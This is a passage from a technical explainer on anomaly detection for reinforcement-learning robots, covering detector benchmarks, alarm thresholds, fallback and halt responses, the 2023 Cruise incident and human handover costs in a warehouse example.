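A live fault changes the robot's route, so at step 2,000 the faulty robot may still be in the aisle while its clean twin is already docking. Comparing the two at the same step then includes the fault's later effects and any difference in position. Since delivery times vary, the warehouse would do better to match runs by stage of delivery. A robot in service has no twin, so even with good matched results, the warehouse still needs an alarm rule that copes with drift.

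### Results on LunarLander

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changed the physics of simulated tasks or corrupted images, and found that ensembles were the best of three ways to measure uncertainty. Mittag and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in July 2026. They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps each. Every fault began at step 166 and lasted until the end of the run, which left 334 steps to detect it. The table shows averages over the nine faults, with 20 runs for each.

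| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 |

PEDM ranked faulty steps best but was the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score on any held-out normal data. Suppose PEDM's normal scores are usually about 1 but reach 10 at one step in the held-out runs. A fault that raises the usual score to 3 makes almost every faulty step score higher than its normal counterpart, so the AUROC is close to 1. But the scores never reach 10, so the alarm never sounds, and the delay is recorded as the rest of the run.

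The averages also hide large differences between faults. The next table gives the best-ranking detector for each.

| Fault | Best-ranking detector | AUROC | Its average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Shuffled readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Missing readings | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Sudden shift in readings | Kernel density estimation | 0.997 | 0.0 |
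| Larger movements | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Sticking engines | Kernel density estimation | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Gradually larger movements | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Late readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Larger movements with main engine only | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

In the last row, PEDM's delay equals the time available, so it raised practically no alarms before the runs ended. CUSUM was the fastest detector for that fault, at 145.9 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so its alarms probably had little to do with the fault. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* also warns that short detection times can be misleading, because a detector that flags almost no runs, or flags every run immediately, can have one.

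For larger movements, the time-series detector's AUROC (0.899) was nearly as high as PEDM's, and it took only 26.9 steps to detect them. A team that compared only AUROC would have chosen PEDM, the slower detector, for a negligible gain.

### How ACTI compares with PEDM

The ACTI study covered LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated runners and walkers, and a small version of the video game Breakout. On the four common faults, ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the 15 detectors, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. Its lead over PEDM was largest for the weakest faults, where ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827.

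ACTI combines several ideas, and the study tested them separately. The first two rows below use only the middle severity, and the others use all five.

| Change to the detector | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average the last 20 scores instead of using one | +0.040 | 4 steps longer |
| Calibrate by time step instead of over the whole run | +0.009 | 16 steps shorter |
| Include the action | +0.010 | 6 steps shorter |
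| Add the reverse model | −0.002, not significant | 2 steps longer |

Smoothing brought the largest gain, about as large as ACTI's whole lead over PEDM, which the study tested without smoothing. Averaging PEDM's scores too might therefore close the gap. The test also favoured smoothing because every fault lasted until the end of the run, so there were no brief faults for it to hide.

The policies were nearly deterministic, so the state already revealed most of what the agent would do. This may explain why including the action helped only a little.

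PEDM's delay was 12.5 steps here, compared with 271.9 in the earlier benchmark. Much of the difference probably comes from the threshold, which was low enough here that about 5% of normal steps exceeded it, though the faults and environments also differed. If those false alarms were independent, even a detector unaffected by the faults would raise an alarm after 20 steps on average. Neither figure therefore shows how quickly PEDM would respond in a warehouse that tolerates a few false alarms per thousand deliveries, so the team needs to measure the delay at the threshold it intends to use.

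Outside the common faults, the hard cases remained difficult to detect. For late readings, ACTI scored about 0.68 in both environments where the fault qualified, and it scored lower than PEDM in LunarLander. For the fault tied to one action, ACTI scored about 0.89 in Breakout, but no detector exceeded 0.65 in Acrobot.

A warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for each one. ACTI and PEDM took about 0.002 and 0.222 milliseconds per transition, so computing time is unlikely to matter when choosing between them. DEXTER typically took 18 milliseconds, but it took 117 in Breakout, which is too slow for this robot.

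The same three researchers wrote both studies, and in the second they tested their own detector on their own benchmark. They chose the main comparisons in advance and published the disappointing result for the reverse model, which makes the work more credible. But all the faults were simulated, and neither study includes confirmation of the rankings by anyone outside the team.

### Testing at the threshold in use

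In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) tested detectors at a strict, fixed false alarm rate, then tried their own on a physical robot. Their detector, also called RAPT, reconstructs a humanoid robot's sensor readings with a recurrent network trained in simulation. It raises an alarm when a single reading or the average over all readings is too improbable. In simulation, they trained five policies for each of four tasks and injected 15 kinds of fault. They measured how many faults each detector caught when 0.5% of normal episodes raised a false alarm, which would mean 20 false alarms a day for the warehouse fleet.

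RAPT had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught 72% of the faults. The second figure is needed because AUROC covers all possible thresholds, including many that would flood an operator with alarms, so it can favour a detector that does poorly at the strict threshold an operator needs. For example, PatchAD, a time-series method, had a higher AUROC than an isolation forest (0.73 against 0.69), but it caught only 16% of the faults, while the isolation forest caught 34%.

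On the physical robot, Munn and colleagues set the thresholds from three normal runs of one minute each. They then made 15 normal runs, some the next day, and 63 runs with faults such as pushes, collisions, heavier payloads and motor failures. RAPT caught 89% of the faulty runs. Results from a real robot are stronger evidence than simulation, but 15 normal runs are too few to confirm a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Even if none had raised an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 18%.

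*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* varies the permitted false alarm rate from 1% to 100% and plots average detection time against balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. The plot lets readers compare delays fairly, between detectors that are equally accurate.

### Alarms in time to prevent harm

All these tests score a detector on whether it notices a change. In their 2024 experiments, Haider and colleagues also checked whether the alarm came before anything dangerous happened. They used a simulated robot arm that had learned to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 normal runs. They then changed the task in five ways, ran the frozen policy 100 times for each, and counted a run as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 cm.

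The first test was the standard one, which counts every step in a changed task as abnormal. PEDM, a recurrent predictor, and a detector that measured the distance to the nearest normal state each had an average AUROC of about 0.9, so on this evidence a team could choose any of the three.

For the second test, they set each detector's threshold so that 99% of normal validation scores fell below it, then measured how long before the dangerous drop the detector raised an alarm. When a sphere replaced the box, the recurrent predictor and the nearest-state detector often raised the alarm only after the drop, despite AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.97.

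The third test measured how early an alarm had to come to prevent an accident. Haider and colleagues replayed each dangerous run from the same starting point and stopped the arm one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on, until stopping prevented the accident. On average, the arm had to be stopped between 10 and 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. In this test, an alarm in a dangerous run counted as correct only if it came early enough for stopping the arm to prevent the accident. An alarm in a harmless run counted as false, even though the task had changed.

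| Change | Dangerous runs out of 100 | Preventable by stopping | PEDM's alarm came in time | Harmless runs with a PEDM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

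With the large box, PEDM raised an alarm in nearly every run, dangerous or harmless, so the alarm contained almost no information about danger.

Across the five changes, the three detectors raised a timely alarm in 52% to 65% of dangerous runs. They raised an alarm in 81% to 85% of harmless runs, but that criterion is easier to meet because an alarm at any moment counts. PEDM had the best average, but the nearest-state detector did better when the box lay near the edge of the table, scoring 92%, because the unusual position was visible from the start. It scored only 10% with the heavy box.

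The figures for the moving box are low partly because the response was to stop the arm. In 41 of the 68 dangerous runs, stopping the arm couldn't have prevented the drop at any point. If the rates are shares of all dangerous runs, as they appear to be, no detector could have scored above 40%. A different response, such as backing away, might have allowed more time.

A warehouse test should record the robot's condition and the outcome of the run separately. If the two share one label, the team can't tell whether a detector is bad at detecting heavy boxes or bad at predicting accidents.

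The rule for counting detections also needs care. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* credits its monitor with a detection if it raises a warning at any point in a failed run. Under this rule, a chance alarm at step 10 counts as a success even if the fault begins at step 1,200. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires the score to exceed the threshold at or after the start of the failure. It treats any alarm in a successful run as false. It also includes processing time in the detection delay, so a slow detector can't look faster than it would be in service.

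### What a credible test report states

Mittag and colleagues list the details that others need to repeat a test, such as the random seeds and software versions. For the warehouse, a credible report would state:

- the version of the policy, the detector's settings and the software versions
- which runs the team used for fitting, calibration and testing, with the dates and robots, and confirmation that no run served more than one purpose
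- the physical size of each fault, the step at which it began, whether it was live or edited into a recording, and who chose the size before seeing any scores
- the number of runs, robots and separately trained policies behind each figure, with a range of uncertainty
- the alarm rule exactly as the robots will use it, and the share of normal runs that raised a false alarm, with fire drills and other rare normal events listed separately
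- the share of runs detected for each fault and severity, instead of only an average
- the delay when the detector did raise an alarm, with the number of misses beside it
- the AUROC from matched comparisons, and the result of the false-label check on clean runs
- the number of harmful runs, how many the planned response could have prevented, and how many of those had an alarm in time
- the faults in the specification that nobody tested, and any change to the test plan after the first results came in

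## Choosing a response: continue, fall back or halt

Even a timely alarm prevents harm only if the robot then does something safer. Haider and colleagues found in tests with a moving box that stopping isn't always enough. The warehouse team has to choose a response for each kind of alarm and check that the robot can still carry it out when something is wrong.

### Five automatic responses

| Response | What it requires | When it suits | How it fails |
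|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and log | A record detailed enough to trace the cause | The condition is unfamiliar but harmless, such as new posters | The fault gets worse before anyone reads the log |
| Slow down | Working brakes, and a task that is safe at low speed | The robot can still steer and detect obstacles but needs more time | A slow robot still hits what it can't detect, and it holds up the others |
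| Switch to a fallback controller | A second controller that works under the fault | The learned policy is unreliable but the hardware works | It depends on the same broken part |
| Retreat to a known state | A record of the way back, and a clear path | The trouble lies ahead, as in a blocked aisle | Somebody has stepped into the path since |
| Halt | Brakes that hold, and a safe place to stand | Any movement could add to the harm | The robot blocks an exit, rolls away or drops its load |

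Slowing down costs little. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, and it halves the position error from a late reading.

In the warehouse, the fallback controller might be a hand-written program that follows the floor markings at 0.3 metres per second. Engineers can inspect it more thoroughly than a neural network, but it's no help if it depends on the part that has failed. If a smudged camera makes the learned policy fail, a program that uses the same camera to find the floor markings will probably fail too. Delayed distance readings or a loose wheel would also affect both controllers. The team should list every sensor and motor that each controller needs, and test the fallback with each of them disconnected. It should also give the fallback an independent way to detect obstacles, such as a bumper switch.

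The fallback also needs its own evidence of safety. Hodge and colleagues distinguish conditions outside the operational design domain from conditions inside it that the training data covered badly. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but the network may not have learned it. A fallback may handle the rare sign well because its designers planned for European roads, but on a Chinese road its safety case may no longer hold either.

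Halting is often the safest choice for a small robot on a level floor. But a drone in mid-air can't halt by cutting its motors, and a warehouse robot may stop in front of a fire exit, on a ramp too steep for its worn brakes, or where a forklift driver doesn't expect it. Braking hard can also tip a tall load. If a new floor coating triggers alarms on 50 robots within a minute, halting them all could block the aisles that staff need to reach them. The response rule should therefore account for where the robot is and how many others have already stopped.

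### When moving again adds harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. Cruise (2024) later filed a law firm's investigation with the state's utilities regulator, along with a technical analysis it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent traced the car's movement after the collision to a misclassified impact and a mapping error, so the case isn't an RL failure.

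The car hit the woman at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and stopped 1.8 seconds later. Exponent judged that the car might not have been able to avoid the collision. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software located her beside the car instead of in front of it, registered the collision as a side impact, and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map labelled the lane edge wrongly, so the software didn't classify its position as a stopping place. After stopping for less than a tenth of a second, the car drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her beneath it.

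The car finally stopped because of a much simpler check, which compared how far its wheels had turned. About 5.8 seconds after the impact, the accumulated difference between one rear wheel and the other three triggered an immediate stop. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

Pulling over makes sense when a car is blocking traffic, but it is dangerous when someone is underneath. Here the choice depended on the position of a person the sensors could barely detect, partly because she was so close. A warehouse robot that has touched something unexpected has a similar problem, because its forward camera can't show what is under the chassis. It should stay where it is until someone has looked underneath, even if it's blocking an aisle.

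### Comparing the costs

For less extreme alarms, the team can compare expected costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm signals danger, and suppose that the three main responses have these invented costs in euros:

$$C_{\text{continue}} = 1000p, \qquad C_{\text{fall back}} = 5 + 100p, \qquad C_{\text{halt}} = 20 + 50p$$

The fixed amounts, 5 and 20, are the losses from interrupting the robot. The amounts multiplied by $p$ are the harm that remains if the danger is real. Falling back has a lower expected loss than continuing when $5 + 100p < 1000p$, or $p > 5/900$ (about 0.0056). Halting has a lower expected loss than falling back when $20 + 50p < 5 + 100p$, or $p > 0.3$.

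| $p$ | Continue | Fall back | Halt | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 5.10 | 20.05 | Continue |
| 0.018 | 18.00 | 6.80 | 20.90 | Fall back |
| 0.24 | 240.00 | 29.00 | 32.00 | Fall back |
| 0.67 | 670.00 | 72.00 | 53.50 | Halt |

If 1.8% of alarms signal danger, falling back is worthwhile even though more than 98% of alarms interrupt a robot that is in no danger. If instead 1.8% of alarms signal real anomalies but only one in five of those is dangerous, $p$ is 0.0036, and continuing has the lowest expected loss.

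The thresholds also depend on how well the fallback works. In the formula, the fallback removes 90% of the harm. If it relied on the failed sensor and removed only half, its cost would be $5 + 500p$, and halting would be the best choice above $p = 0.033$, instead of above $p = 0.3$. Halting in front of a fire exit might have a fixed cost of 200 euros, in which case falling back would be cheaper than halting at any $p$.

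The calculation treats an injury as a sum of money, and a small enough $p$ can make any risk look acceptable. Conditions in the specification's "Urgent" column, such as a person within three metres, should therefore trigger their own responses regardless of the calculation's result.

### Handing over while the fallback can still recover

A fallback is useful only if it takes over early enough. Reachability analysis determines which states a system can get to from its current state, so a monitor can use it to find the set of states from which the fallback can still bring the robot to safety. The robot should switch to the fallback before it leaves this set.

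One possible fallback is simply to brake. With one 30 kg box on board, the robot slows by 2 metres per second every second, as in the earlier braking example. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 0.15 metres during a one-step delay and another 0.56 metres while braking, so it needs about 0.71 metres to stop. If the nearest shelf is 0.8 metres away, the fallback can still prevent a collision.

With a second box on top, it slows by only 1.54 metres per second every second and needs about 0.88 metres to stop. The robot at 0.8 metres is now outside the recoverable set, even though its position and speed haven't changed. A monitor that computed the set for a normal load would switch too late. If the robot can't measure a fault, the team has to leave a margin, for instance by computing the set for the heaviest load they consider possible.

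Braking on a flat floor is easy to calculate, but a humanoid robot has too many joints and contacts for this. In October 2026, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, instead trained a network to predict whether a balancing policy could rescue the robot. Let $g(x)$ be 0 if the robot is standing upright and still in state $x$, and 1 otherwise. The network estimates

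$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{0 \le k \le K} g(x_k)\right]$$

where $x_0 = x$ and the later states $x_k$ are those that the balancing policy leads to over the next $K$ steps. With $K = 150$, or three seconds, $V(x)$ is the probability that the policy fails to bring the robot to rest in that time. The version used for switching replaces the 0 and 1 with a graded measure of how far the robot is from standing still, which is easier to learn.

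The network needs training examples near the edge of the recoverable set, and ordinary walking rarely produces them. Placing a simulated robot in arbitrary poses doesn't work either, because even a small error can push one body part into another and corrupt the simulation. Feng and colleagues therefore trained an exploration policy that drives the robot into unfamiliar states while avoiding those from which it clearly can't recover. The balancing policy then takes over, and its success or failure becomes new training data. Over 30 rounds, the share of recoverable states that the network identified after strong pushes rose from 67% to 89%. If the network's prediction for a state is too uncertain, the monitor treats it as unrecoverable and switches.

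The whole system was tested on a simulated walking robot, with 4,096 trials per setting. A "degraded" walking policy received very noisy readings and sometimes none.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without the monitor | Falls with the monitor | Trials in which balancing took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.3 seconds | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
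| Degraded | 0.3 seconds | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the healthy policy and the longest pushes, the monitor prevented only about a quarter of the falls. It predicted all the others, but the balancing policy either took over too late or couldn't cope with the push. With the degraded policy, falls became far rarer, which protects the hardware. But the balancing policy took over in more than nine trials out of ten, so the robot often stopped walking, which does little for the task.

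The noise in these tests disturbed the walking policy. On a real robot, a broken sensor could also give wrong readings to the monitor and the balancing policy. Feng and colleagues describe the learned predictions as uncalibrated, so a predicted failure probability of 10% needn't mean one failure in ten. They demonstrated the monitor on a physical robot but gave no success rate.

### Giving up as little of the task as possible

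A humanoid in the middle of a flip can't slow down or halt. Ju, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) trained three RL policies for this situation in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*. The nominal policy performs the flip. The abort policy abandons the flip and is meant to land the robot on its feet. The protective-fall policy lets the robot fall but is meant to protect its head and hands.

Their system, VAPS (viability-aware policy selection), chooses among them 50 times a second. For the nominal and abort policies, a network predicts the probability of avoiding a fall over the next second:

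$$V_i(s_t) = \Pr\left(\Delta_i(s_t) > 50\right)$$

where $\Delta_i(s_t)$ is the number of steps until the robot would fall if policy $i$ were in control from state $s_t$. The selection rule is:

1. If the nominal policy's prediction is above 0.2, continue the flip.
2. Otherwise, if the abort policy's prediction is above 0.87, abort.
3. Otherwise, make a protective fall.

Ju and colleagues set these thresholds so that at most 1% of held-out stable episodes raised a false alarm. At the strongest simulated disturbance, the nominal policy completed only 15% of its trials. Aborting restored a stance in 62%, and protective falling kept the head off the ground in 96%. Each percentage uses a different success criterion, so they don't show that falling is the best choice. The hands still touched the ground in 22% of the protective falls.

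A further test compared complete systems under a mixture of disturbances:

| Response to an alarm | Flips completed | Falls | Head contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Always abort | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Always make a protective fall | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Choose with VAPS | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

Responding to alarms reduced completed flips by 2.5 percentage points but nearly eliminated head contact. VAPS fell much more often than the system that always aborted. In nearly one episode in five, it probably selected a fall when aborting would have kept the robot upright. But when the abort-only system failed to prevent a fall, the peak force on the head averaged about 1,080 newtons, compared with 29 newtons in falls with VAPS. An owner who worries most about the sensors in the head would prefer VAPS, while one who wants to avoid all falls might prefer the abort-only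 system.

Ju and colleagues found that the training states mattered more than the network's design, memory and sensors combined. The predictors worked best when they learned from the states in which each policy takes over. The warehouse should likewise test its fallback starting from the states in which alarms occur, such as halfway round a corner at full speed, because a fallback that works from a standstill may not work there.

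Ju and colleagues tried training one policy to do everything by adding the damage penalties to the nominal policy's reward, but the head still touched the ground in 24% of episodes. The best single network trained to imitate VAPS reduced this only to about 10%. Separate controllers are also easier to maintain, because when the nominal policy is updated, only its own predictor needs retraining. VAPS protected the robot's head with all 16 partly trained versions of the nominal policy that they tried.

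### Trying several recovery actions in turn

A slow-moving robot has time to try more than one response. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) built a series of escalating recovery actions for a four-legged robot that navigates by camera. The robot's policy learned by imitating human operators, not by RL, but the same series could also work with an RL policy.

When the detector raises an alarm, the system computes which parts of the camera image contributed most to the anomaly score. If they lie on one side of the image, the robot turns toward the other side. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent actions in reverse. If the alarm persists after a set number of attempts, the robot halts and asks for help.

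The robot recovered more often when it used the location of the problem to choose its actions. In 20 trials where a person or object suddenly appeared at close range, it detected and handled 17, compared with 11 when it chose recovery actions at random. In cluttered corners that it could leave with a few movements, the figures were 15 and 11. It still failed in some of these corners, partly because misleading image regions steered it back in.

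When the camera image went black, the robot correctly asked for help in all 20 trials, but took five seconds each time. On the ladder, it can call for help only after its other attempts have failed, so it probably spent those seconds trying to recover without a picture. Moving can't repair a dead camera, so a warehouse robot with such a fault should skip the ladder and halt at once if it's in a safe place to do so.

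Backing up is also risky, because the path the robot drove along may no longer be clear. If the wheels slip, replaying the wheel commands in reverse may not retrace that path. The warehouse robot would need a rear sensor to retreat safely.

### Choosing a fallback with a language model

Engineers can't write a rule for every unusual scene. For example, a drone could land on a burning roof without breaking any of its position or speed limits. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that uses a language model to choose a response. AESOP controls a drone with model predictive control instead of RL. It repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead using equations for the drone's movement, and carries out only the first step of each plan.

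AESOP works in three stages:

1. A small language model turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers, and a fast detector compares this list with those from normal flights. It can do this 20 times a second.
2. After an alarm, a larger language model decides whether to continue or to use one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field.
3. While waiting for the answer, the planner makes only movements that keep all the available fallbacks possible. In practice, the drone usually slows down.

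In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback area the language model chose. A planner that ignored the model's response time succeeded in only 23% of scenarios, and one that started planning a recovery only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

The 100% success rate doesn't show that the language model chose correctly. In a separate test on text descriptions of unusual scenes, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback in 89% of dangerous cases and in 10% of harmless ones. Newer models may choose better, but they have to answer in time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for a reply. In the hardware timing tests, GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average, far longer than the simulated planner kept its options available.

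Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen area if the reply arrives within the time limit and a suitable plan exists at the start. The proof also assumes that the drone moves as the equations predict. This assumption is reasonable when the anomaly is a burning roof, but not when it is a damaged propeller. Among the warehouse faults, the method is therefore much better suited to an unfamiliar object in an aisle than to worn brakes.

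Another approach is to do the slow reasoning beforehand, so that the robot doesn't have to wait for a language model in an emergency. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes FORTRESS, which uses language and vision models to identify fallback destinations and unsafe regions. When a monitor raises an alarm, an existing motion planner, not an RL policy, quickly computes a path that avoids those regions. But a destination that was empty when chosen may since have filled with pallets or people, so the robot should check it again before setting off.

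### Preventing rapid switching

Switching to a fallback can hide the fault that triggered the switch. Suppose an overloaded robot has an anomaly score of 6 at full speed, above its alarm threshold of 5. The fallback slows it to 0.3 metres per second, where the extra weight is hard to detect, and the score falls to 2. If the learned policy takes over again, the robot speeds up and the score returns to 6. If each cycle takes ten seconds, the robot would switch to the fallback about 30 times in a five-minute delivery. Every switch could jolt the load, and neither controller would have long enough to complete a manoeuvre.

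A common remedy is hysteresis, where the threshold for returning is lower than the threshold for switching away. The robot might switch to the fallback when its score rises above 5 and return only when it falls below 3. This prevents repeated switching when a score hovers around 5, but it doesn't help the overloaded robot, whose score drops to 2. Requiring a minimum time in the fallback only slows the cycle. The robot should return only when there is evidence that the fault has gone, such as a normal weight reading or a successful braking test.

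The humanoid systems avoid the problem with stricter rules. VAPS can move from the flip to an abort, and from an abort to a protective fall, but never back within the same manoeuvre. Feng and colleagues keep the balancing policy in control until the robot is standing still. The warehouse robot could similarly stay on the fallback until the end of the delivery, and halt if the fallback also triggers an alarm. A person would then decide separately whether to return to the learned policy.

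The detector must also suit the controller in use. If engineers fitted it only to runs of the learned policy, it may flag a robot creeping along the floor markings because the policy never drives that way. The second alarm would be false, and the robot would halt almost every time it fell back. The team should record normal runs under the fallback and calibrate a separate threshold for them.

### Testing the detector and the response together

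Suppose the detector gives a timely alarm in 90% of dangerous runs, and the fallback succeeds in 90% of its own tests. If the two results were independent, together they would prevent harm in 81% of dangerous runs. In practice, they may do worse, because a fault that is hard to detect produces late alarms, and the fallback then starts closer to the obstacle than it did in its tests.

A simulator allows a direct comparison of the responses. Ju and colleagues saved the state of the simulated robot at many moments and ran each candidate policy from the same state. The warehouse team could do the same at each alarm and record what happens if the robot continues, falls back or halts. The share of cases in which continuing leads to harm estimates $p$, and the harm that still occurs when the robot falls back or halts replaces the invented figures. The test should include false alarms on healthy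 robots in busy aisles, because an unnecessary halt can also cause a collision.

Physical tests can then check each fallback before the full system. Ju and colleagues first triggered the switches by hand on a real humanoid. Aborting restored a stance in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective fall spared the head and hands in 12 of 16. With the full system in control, the policy it selected achieved its aim in 15 of 18 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 96%. Ju and colleagues had also raised the nominal threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 to make the robot switch more often. This tested the fallbacks more, but the trials don't show how often the robot would switch in service.

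For the warehouse, a joint test should compare the share of dangerous runs that end in harm, the share of healthy runs that end in harm, and the share of healthy runs that deliver late, with the monitor on and off. If a robot correctly detects a dragging wheel but then halts in the path of a forklift, the run counts as ending in harm.

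## Handing over to a person and returning to service

Once a robot has halted or switched to its fallback, someone has to decide what happens next. Calling a person helps only if that person has information, time and authority that the robot lacks.

A remote operator needs information the robot lacks, enough time to understand the scene, and permission to act. If the robot's camera is smudged, an operator who sees only its picture has no extra information, but a colleague standing in the aisle does. Some companies deliberately restrict permission to act. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only the Waymo team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Similarly, a warehouse operator who may advise a robot but not drive it can't free one that has to back up two metres.

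### Waiting safely for an answer

Suppose a robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second towards a shelf 4.5 metres away. It will hit the shelf in three seconds, but an operator might need eight seconds to notice the alarm, look at the picture, understand it and take control. Carrying one 30 kg box, the robot needs about 0.71 metres to stop, so it has to begin braking within 2.5 seconds. It must therefore brake by itself and call the operator once it has stopped.

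The eight seconds also start only when the detector has responded and an operator is free. A direct handover can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{harm}} > t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{takeover}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the anomaly to the harm. With a detection delay of six seconds, no queue, eight seconds for the takeover and one second to brake, the harm would have to be more than 15 seconds away. At 1.5 metres per second, that is over 22 metres of clear floor.

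The waiting behaviour has to stay safe for the longest delay the team expects. A robot parked in an empty bay can wait for hours, but a hovering drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts.

### Two hundred alarms a day

At three minutes each, the 200 false alarms a day that a 5% rate produces take ten staff hours.

The wait for an operator depends on how the alarms are spread over the day. If they arrive independently over 24 hours, a single operator post is busy 42% of the time and the average wait is about a minute. If all the deliveries take place in one 12-hour shift, the operator is busy 83% of the time and the average wait rises to seven and a half minutes. Cutting false alarms to 0.5% of runs would reduce the work to one hour a day.

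Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or carelessly after many false alarms. If 1.8% of alarms are real, there is a 40% chance that the next 50 are all false. An operator who has just dismissed 50 in a row may reasonably expect another false one and stop looking closely. If operators wrongly dismiss 30% of real alarms, they act on only 63% of anomalous runs even when the detector catches 90%. The warehouse can estimate how often operators miss real alarms by mixing alarms from staged faults into the normal workload and counting how many they recognise.

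Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI* that fewer human interventions may save money, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

A good alarm message shortens the three minutes and makes careless dismissal less likely. An anomaly score of 0.0002 means nothing to most operators. For the overloaded robot, a useful message would contain facts like these:

- Robot 112 has stopped in aisle 12 and can stay there for 20 minutes without blocking an exit.
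- It braked with the usual force but slowed only to 0.846 metres per second instead of 0.80.
- The order record lists one 30 kg box.
- Two other robots braked normally in the same aisle within the last ten minutes.
- The operator can keep the robot there, send a colleague to look at the load, or let the robot creep to the service bay.
- If nobody answers, it stays where it is.

Because the other two robots are healthy, a slippery floor is a less likely cause, so the operator can guess that the load or the brakes are at fault. A short video from before the alarm would also help, if the camera works.

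### Learning when to ask

A robot can also learn when to ask for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for robots that learn by imitating a human supervisor, in which either of two tests can trigger a request.

The novelty test trains several copies of the policy on different random samples of the supervisor's actions. If the copies propose very different actions in a state, that state is probably unfamiliar. The risk test uses a network $\hat{Q}$ that estimates the discounted probability of reaching the goal from the current state and action $a$:

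$$\text{Risk}(s, a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s, a)$$

The risk estimate detects familiar but difficult moments, such as threading a ring over a peg. It is unreliable in unfamiliar states, so novelty alone is enough to trigger a request for human help there.

The supervisor specifies how often the robot may request help. If the limit is 1% of steps, the method sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the values in states the robot has visited. The robot takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and its risk has fallen below the median. The gap between the two risk thresholds reduces how often control switches back and forth.

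Hoque and colleagues describe the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C \cdot (L + I)$$

where $C$ is the expected number of takeovers, $L$ is the number of steps lost in switching to the person and back, and $I$ is the expected number of actions the person performs in each takeover. If switching takes long, a few long takeovers cost less than many short ones.

In one test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With one method, the person watched all the robots continuously and decided when to intervene, which left no time for the game.

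| Method | Takeovers | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| Continuous watching | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |

In LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger, two older methods, the robot requests help when it predicts that its action will differ from the person's. The comparison suggests that well-chosen requests can work better than constant watching. The robots could wait safely for help, so the comparison provides little evidence about emergencies.

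The workload would also be far too high for the warehouse. In a separate test where the trained robot could request help, it completed all 20 trials but averaged 1.35 takeovers per trial. At that rate, the fleet would need 5,400 takeovers a day. Keeping requests to 200 a day would require a budget of about 0.0017% of steps, and setting the threshold from whole runs would be safer. Both tests could also miss an extra box until the robot brakes.

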